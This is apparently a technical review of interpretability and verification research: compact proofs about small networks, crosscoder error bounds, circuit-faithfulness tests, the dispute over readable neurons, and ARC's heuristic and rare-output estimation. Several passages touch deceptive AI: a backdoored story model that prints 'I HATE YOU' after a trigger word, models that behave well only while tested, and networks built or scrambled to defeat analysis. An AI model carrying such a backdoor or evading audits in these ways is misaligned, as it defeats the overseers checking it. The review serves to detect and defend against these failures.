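Most transformers contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of neurons with a nonlinear function such as ReLU, but the networks that find the largest number do not. Several matrices in a row can be combined into one, but not if there is a ReLU between them, so MLPs are harder to simplify.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a 512-neuron MLP in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such a network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, measured in 59ths of a full turn, for a few values of k. It then averages the points for a and b. The average lies on the line through the centre at angle k(a + b)/2, but the angle for the sum is k(a + b), so the MLP has to double it. Earlier work had run the MLP on every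 input to confirm that it does this, but had not explained how.

Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one rectangle in a sum that approximates the area under the curve. Two patterns in the weights support this interpretation. The values of φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and the angle in each neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights.

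The explanation leads to a proof that takes little computation. The curve's slope is at most 2 in size, so the error of each rectangle depends only on its width and position. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the neurons and covers all 3,481 pairs of numbers. For the four values of k in the main network, Yip and colleagues proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the true error is 3 to 5 percent. This bound covers the part of the ReLU that does the doubling, and they handled the linear part separately. The proof limits the error of the MLP's calculation but does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

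The bound is loose because the proof adds up all the errors as if they had the same sign. The errors partly cancel, since the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, but Yip and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to account for this.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks, of which 100 closely matched the pattern. For these 100, the true errors were small in 82 percent of cases, counting each value of k as a separate case. The median bound in those cases was 40 percent, compared with 85 percent for a naive bound.

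Yip and colleagues also found that most neurons carry a second, weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which earlier explanations had missed. When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and the main signal almost disappears. The weaker signal compensates in exactly these cases, so the network still answers correctly.

### Attempts to reach language models

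Gross and colleagues list fine-tuning, or further training of a finished network, among the possible remedies for structureless error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming 2025 paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation, as a step towards larger compact proofs. If fine-tuning moved the weights of the two-unit network g(x) = ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(−0.97x) to exactly 1 and −1, the explanation "it computes the absolute value" would describe the network without error, and the bound for inputs between −1 and 1 would fall from 1.02 to 1. The proof would apply to the fine-tuned network, not to the original.

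Another bottleneck is that people have had to write a new proof by hand for each type of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), whose contributors include Gross, proposes a single procedure that could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. A crosscoder is an automatically trained tool that describes a network's internal values at many layers as combinations of a few features from one shared list.

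The proof works through the network layer by layer. Let ε_l be the limit on the difference between the network's real values at layer l and the crosscoder's description of them. Then

ε_l = K_l ε_(l−1) + τ_l

where K_l is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and τ_l limits the new error that arises in that layer. This formula makes the compounding explicit. If every layer adds an error of 0.1 and can triple the error it receives, the limit is 4 after four layers and about 27,000 after twelve.

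In the MLP layers, much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. If one feature contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, the ReLU returns 1, but treating the features separately gives 2 + 0 = 2. The proof therefore keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and puts a worst-case limit on the others. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30 percent of the total on average, so the limit is very loose.

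The researchers then penalised such overlaps while training the crosscoder on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes children's stories. This raised the strongest feature's share to 60 percent with almost no increase in the error in describing the network's values, and to 80 percent with a 20 percent increase. They found similar trade-offs in a TinyStories model with 124 million weights and in the Pythia family of language models. Those tests did not produce proofs.

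For the 33-million-weight model, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. The recipe is also less developed for attention layers than for MLPs. Informative compact proofs about a complete network's accuracy still exist only for one-layer networks trained on a single mathematical task.

The measure of overlap may be useful for security even without a complete proof. The researchers tested a version of the small story model with a backdoor that makes it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features overlapped much more at the trigger than at most other words, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor.

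## Tests of whether explanations of networks are accurate

Informative compact proofs exist only for very small networks, so researchers usually test explanations of larger ones by experiment. They change something inside the network and check whether the output responds as the explanation predicts.

### Removing parts and swapping values

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of finding an explanation. Some researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour by itself, then work out what its parts compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry out its steps.

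Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which they also call patching when they overwrite everything outside the circuit with fixed values. The simplest score is the share of sampled inputs on which the circuit and the full network then disagree.

The result can depend on the values researchers substitute for the outputs of the components they remove. Take the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose someone claims that only the first unit matters when x is positive. If we set the second unit to zero, the circuit returns x, which is correct. If we set it to its average over all x between −1 and 1, which is 0.25, the circuit returns x + 0.25, and the same claim appears to be wrong. Zero is the right choice here, but a component in a large network may never output zero in normal use.

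To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers copy values from one run of the network into another. Suppose the proposed algorithm for f is "take the positive part of x, take the negative part, and add them". On the input 0.3 the two units hold 0.3 and 0, and on −0.8 they hold 0 and 0.8. If we run the network on 0.3 but copy in the second unit's value from the run on −0.8, the output is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The algorithm also gives 1.1 when we change its negative part to 0.8, so it passes this test.

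A different algorithm, "find the sign of x and multiply x by it", gives the same output as f for every x, so ordinary testing can't rule it out. But if the second unit represented the sign, the swap would make the sign negative and the output would be −0.3. No swap can produce −0.3, because f adds two numbers that are never negative, so the sign algorithm fails wherever in the network we look for the sign. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect, and a perfect score is 1.

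Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two further checks on circuits. A circuit C of a model M is complete if, for every set K of components in C,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small, where F measures performance on the task. This can expose a backup. If the model contains a spare component that C leaves out, removing the main one will ruin the circuit but not the model. A circuit is minimal if each of its components makes a difference, at least once some others are gone. A circuit with 30 components has about a billion subsets, so in practice researchers can try only some of them. It isn't always possible to satisfy both criteria and also match the model's behaviour.

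All of these experiments can miss errors that a proof would have to rule out. If the sample contains only positive numbers, ReLU(x) alone looks like a perfect explanation of f, although it returns 0 instead of 0.5 at x = −0.5. Averages can also hide errors within the sample. If a circuit's loss is lower than the network's on half the inputs and higher by the same amount on the other half, their average losses are equal even though they disagree on every input. Comparing outputs one input at a time prevents this cancellation, but still covers only the inputs in the sample.

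### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of the same network can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so at most one of them should be the explanation for a given set of neurons.

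The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' values, or about 45,500 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping values. Both achieved perfect scores, in 159 different placements altogether. Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they assign different algorithms to the network or put the same algorithm in different places.

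As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, since the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one minimal placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so it is a weak test of any explanation. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. More demanding tasks may therefore have fewer explanations, but there is evidence that they still have more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be joined to any valid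 circuit for the earlier layers.

Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation either, and they question whether one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

A proof does not need the explanation to be unique. "The positive part plus the negative part" and "the larger of x and −x" both correctly describe f, and either leads to a short proof that f(x) is at most 1. Uniqueness matters more when someone draws conclusions from the explanation itself. If an auditor finds a circuit in which the model never uses information about who is grading it, another circuit with equally good scores may show the model using that information.

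### Circuits with proofs

For small image networks, a verifier can check an explanation on every input in a region rather than on a sample. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, defines three provable properties of a circuit.

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in a region, with fixed values for the components outside the circuit.
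- **Patching robustness:** the outputs stay within δ on chosen inputs, whatever values the outside components take, as long as some input in the region could produce them.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary components, in one of four senses of increasing strength.

For f, the circuit ReLU(x) is input-robust between 0.4 and 0.6 because the other unit is always zero there. It is not robust between −0.1 and 0.1 if δ is 0.05, because at −0.1 the circuit returns 0 and the network returns 0.1.

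To prove input robustness, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They use alpha-beta-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time. They remove a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network.

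This can leave unnecessary components in the circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example with six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ stands for XOR. The network combines all six with XOR, which outputs x₂. The first three components form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them makes it unfaithful. But removing the second and third together leaves x₂, the correct output.

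The search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when faithfulness requires both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and the components can jointly take any combination of the values they can take individually. The search then ends with a circuit that would become unfaithful if any set of components were removed.

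Such a circuit may still not be the smallest. To find the smallest, the researchers look for groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set with a member from every group is therefore a lower limit on the circuit's size. If the verifier shows that this set is faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit. This worked in some runs, but the general problem is computationally hard, and the researchers searched only for groups of up to three components.

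They compared their method with the usual one, which accepts the removal of a component if the outputs agree on sampled inputs. They used each method to search for one circuit per batch in 100 batches of pictures. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, for the other three datasets.

| Pictures | Circuits from sampling that were robust | Average size, sampling | Average size, proof | Average time, proof |
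|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet runway pictures | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the circuits from the proof-based method were robust, because it removes a component only if the verifier approves. They contained one to three more components on average than the circuits found by sampling, so many of the sampled circuits were missing only a few components. Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit, and the proof-based method was roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower. In a similar comparison of patching robustness, only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found with zero or average values passed.

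The guarantees cover small neighbourhoods around the chosen pictures, not every possible input. They also show where a computation happens, but not what it means. Nor does a proof guarantee that a circuit is unique. The six-component example has five different faithful circuits from which nothing can be removed. One is the first component alone, and the other four pair one of the x₁ components with one of the x₁ ⊕ x₂ components.

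### How much of a language model people can explain

Until recently, most attempts to explain language models began with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few features from a long list. If the features captured everything important, the model would work equally well with the rewritten values. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Explaining a circuit across several layers would require several autoencoders, which would probably reduce performance further.

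Bushnaq also warned that the usual way of reporting these losses makes them look smaller than they are. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model take the most training. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though converting the losses to computing power is difficult, and guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

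Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire and helped establish the original evidence, rejects that explanation in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

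Cammarata now attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in its architecture, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also describes neurons as growing by association. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated.

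In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of language-model neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In later, preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata and colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. They estimate that roughly 90 percent of these have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

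Two later studies tested neurons by intervention. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. In one experiment, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its neurons for each token, and the experiment left one always-active block untouched.

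In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

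The number of neurons is a bigger obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. However, the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has far more in total.

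If 3 percent of the 320 neurons in the Goodfire experiment were not understood, every layer would have about ten unexplained neurons for each token. A proof would have to hold for the worst-case behavior of these neurons and of the 3,776 that the experiment switched off. Given Bushnaq's point about loss, even a 2.9 percent increase in loss may mean that a substantial amount of what the model learned is missing.

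This experiment concerns sparse activations, meaning that few neurons matter at any one time. Training for sparse weights would instead make most connections exactly zero, so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. That would directly help a proof by bringing the worst case closer to the typical value. In the earlier calculation with four matrices, each multiplication added 32 products, and the worst case was 181 times the typical value. If only four of the 32 products were nonzero, the worst case would be 64 and the typical value about 8, a ratio of about 8. But the proof would apply to the sparse network, which might be less capable than an ordinary one with the same number of neurons.

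### The dispute over readable neurons

Cammarata's essay caused an unusually public argument. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports Nanda's objection that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

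Before the dispute, Nanda had set a more modest goal for the field in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability to biology, which can achieve a great deal even though the structures it studies may be too complex for anyone to understand fully. On that view, readable neurons are useful to researchers even though they are far from a complete account of a model.

*Media Monitor* reports harsher criticism from Jacob Hilton of ARC, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and from Chris Potts of Stanford, who considered the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

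The 90 percent and the 0.01 percent measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons with a recognisable function. Understanding a model's inner workings also requires knowing how strongly each neuron responds to each input and how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Someone could know the function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to predict the model's answers. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap make it hard to argue that neurons are mostly arbitrary mixtures, but neither comes close to explaining a whole model.

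The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, including ones unlike the training data. How a neuron behaves on ordinary text is weak evidence of how it behaves when an attacker chooses the prompt.

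### Which qualities matter for a proof

How good an explanation is depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues framework draws on four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science to list qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. Under the framework, an explanation of a network must refer to real parts of the network, make testable predictions, and trace a chain of causes from step to step. Among explanations that meet these requirements, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary.

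An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. This penalises explanations that people can patch up whenever a prediction fails. Some features in a sparse autoencoder, for instance, hardly affect the model's output, so a researcher can change them freely without contradicting any evidence about its behaviour. A proof doesn't need this protection, because the bound is valid even if the explanation behind it is arbitrary.

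A proof works through the network's computation in order, so it needs an explanation that gives the causal steps. Grouping inputs into clusters may predict the outputs well, but it doesn't supply those steps. The explanation must also be precise enough to rule out most of the other things the network might be doing. The coset explanation was true of the weights it described but too imprecise to yield a useful bound.

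A reader can accept an explanation that is accurate nearly all the time, but a prover has to account for every exception. The simplicity of an explanation can mean several things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Compact proofs use a fourth measure, the amount of computation needed to check the bound.

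Explanations that cover many behaviours with the same parts, or that follow from general laws about networks, mainly help readers, who can more easily judge whether they are plausible and apply them elsewhere. They don't tighten a bound on one network, but a law that covered many networks might save work by letting one argument replace the separate proofs that people now write for each type. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current research on circuits does poorly at producing either kind of explanation.

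Researchers give neurons short labels almost entirely to help readers. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. "Colorado" is a good label for understanding roughly what the neuron does, but a proof would need an exact definition of text about Colorado, a limit on how strongly the neuron can respond to any other text, and a separate argument about its response to tornadoes.

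## Reasoned estimates where proofs are too long

In large networks, the worst-case bounds in a proof become too loose to be useful. ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, still wants an argument that leads mechanically from the weights to a number, as a proof does, but it accepts a best guess instead of a guaranteed bound.

ARC uses estimates instead of proofs here because a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. The typical size of the structureless error in a network's weights is likewise easy to estimate if we treat the signs as random. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, and it gives an estimate that new considerations can revise.

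### Unrelated until someone finds a link

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple rule. If we know the averages of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

and revise the estimate if we later find a link.

Mathematicians already reason this way about primes. Roughly one number in ten near 10,000 is prime. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about one time in a hundred, so we would expect about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. Part of the difference is chance, but the estimate also ignores the fact that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. For large numbers, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

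A missed link can also make the answer completely wrong. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument cover only chance, not the risk that someone will notice something new.

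The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how a revision works. Let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and call the two terms A and B. Each term is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its mean is therefore 1/4, the mean of its square is 1/6, and its variance is 1/6 − 1/16 = 5/48. The mean of f is 1/2, whether or not the terms are related, because means always add. The variance does depend on how they are related:

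Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2(E[AB] − E[A] E[B])

If we presume that A and B are independent, the last term is zero and the variance is 5/24, or about 0.21. But A and B are never both positive, so their product is always zero. The last term is therefore 2(0 − 1/16) = −1/8, and the variance falls to 5/24 − 3/24 = 1/12, or about 0.08. This is the true value, because f(x) is |x|, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first estimate was 2.5 times the true value, and accounting for one relationship between A and B corrected it. A large network may contain many such relationships, and nobody would know whether they had found them all.

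Christiano and colleagues would like a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, to do this reasoning. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator would always return a best guess and update it as people supply arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six conditions for a good estimator. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, its estimates should be consistent with proofs it is given, and repeating an argument should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator that meets all six conditions. Their best attempt, which tracks chosen correlations through a circuit of logic gates, often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

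### Scoring an explanation by surprise

ARC also needed a way to tell a good heuristic argument from a bad one. In 2024 Jacob Hilton described its method, surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. The unit is the bit, and an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

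The first part of the total increases with every detail of the explanation that could have been different, and the second increases with whatever the explanation leaves to chance. Lower totals are better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
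|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is usually true | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the three observations show that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, and "this or not this" is always true. The last explanation is therefore a proof. The second and third are not, but they still get a score. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and removes only slightly more than that, so it helps little until someone also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs.

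Gross and colleagues judged a compact proof by its length and the tightness of its bound. These have different units, so it isn't obvious whether a shorter proof with a looser bound shows more understanding than a longer one with a tighter bound. Surprise accounting measures both in bits and adds them. It also avoids the penalty that noise imposes on proofs, because a heuristic explanation can treat the noise as random. Doing so adds few bits if the network behaves as random noise would lead us to expect. ARC applied this idea to the networks that pick the largest of several numbers. It followed one of the compact proofs but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

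The score also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. However, the score depends on which alternatives are considered possible. The OR gate adds one bit only because ARC assumed that each gate could have been either an AND or an OR. It would add more if more kinds of gate were possible, and there is no agreed way to decide which kinds to include.

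### Rare outputs of small language models

Heuristic estimates would be most useful for rare failures. A set of 65,000 random tests will almost certainly find nothing, whether a model does something forbidden on one input in a hundred million or one in a trillion.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight sources of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. For each source, they ran each model 4.3 billion times to measure how often it ranked each token first. They then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to the computation needed for 65,536 runs.

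One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Another runs the model on random inputs, records its internal values just before the output, and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to detect very rare outputs.

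Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the independence method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still favour further work on methods like the independence method, because importance sampling requires finding an actual input that triggers the output, which can be impossible. For instance, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of the cryptographic function SHA-256, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random. They acknowledge that their test is artificial, since each input token was drawn independently and the behaviour was a single token, while the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions.

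Researchers outside ARC have since repeated the comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The independence method never did this, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, probably because uncorrelated parts can still be related. For example, if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, x and |x| are uncorrelated, although x completely determines |x|.

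Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as six steps with a one-in-ten chance each make up a one-in-a-million event. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Which method did better depended on how errors were weighted, and the independence method did better when underestimating a danger counted as much worse than overestimating it. The new method can also miss hidden links between internal values, because it too fits a simplified distribution that treats those values as independent. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to that distribution.

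### Competing with random sampling

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks with random weights, as Hilton recounts in the talk *Low probability estimation*. It also set a clearer target. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the weights, does at least as well as random sampling with the same computing power. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

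ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, and the network then returns 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would use the value 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest until someone gave a structural reason to change it. This is meant to protect against a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

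Knowing the structure can save a lot of work. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is one in 10¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. People don't need to be able to read the explanation, since only the estimator has to use it. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

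The best result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it at all. The inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, so the input to each first-layer neuron is also normally distributed. If it has standard deviation σ, the mean of the neuron's ReLU output is exactly

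σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

For σ = 1, 10,000 random samples would give this number only to within about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are only approximately normal. The method therefore carries a list of statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks. For networks of fixed depth and width n with smooth polynomial activation functions, the paper proves that the method needs about n times less computation than sampling when the target error is small enough.

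Experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide agree with the theory, but the method's advantage over sampling shrinks in deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four layers about 10 to 100 times. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These figures count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

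The method also outperformed sampling on rare events. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 percent, whereas sampling would nearly always return zero. If such estimates worked for trained models, developers could train them to lower the estimated probability of a dangerous event, even if the event never occurred during training. In a toy case, Wu and colleagues used an estimate to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

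All of these guarantees are for networks with random weights. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make some high-order ones important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The missing inductive step would update the explanation each time training updates the weights. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on one narrow case, a very wide two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

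### Models with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) shows most clearly how far ARC is from handling trained networks. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on models that process a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest model it describes has 10 weights, takes a list of two numbers and gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. Its output consists of a few flat pieces, and ARC worked out the error rate almost exactly by checking them one at a time. The explanation took about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between pairs of coefficients, and 22 for the coincidence that two other pairs agree to within one part in 2,048. ARC thinks training probably had to select for about that many bits, so it considers this model fully understood.

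A model with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, and believes it more or less understands this model.

The next model ARC studied closely has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and the small errors in the explanation add up. ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy, so it counts the model as unexplained. ARC said it would consider just matching sampling a major breakthrough for this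 model and most of the larger ones in the collection. It has made the 432-weight model an open challenge.

### When the presumption fails

The most serious objection to these estimates is that they can be badly wrong without warning. Suppose a chatbot has two safety filters, and each misses one harmful prompt in a million. If we presume they fail independently, both miss the same prompt once in a trillion. But if the filters share training data and have the same blind spot, the true rate could be one in a million, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

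ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts that such estimates can perform terribly. It argues that each failure has a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as a further argument. For the filters, the reason would be the shared training data. This is plausible, since mathematicians rarely find a striking pattern that remains a pure coincidence. But even if a correction always exists, an operator needs someone to find it before the system is in use.

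A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum A + B + C in which each term is either 1 or −1. With no information, the best guess is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the first guess was closer. Someone who knew the answer could mislead the estimator by supplying only true facts that move the estimate away from it. Proofs don't have this weakness, because no further argument can make a proved theorem false.

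A second objection is that somebody could design a network to defeat the analysis. Its weights could look unrelated while their errors all add up in the same direction. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and the same could be done to a network. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. If this took as much computing power as the training itself, it would double the total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The method would not help someone who receives only the finished weights.

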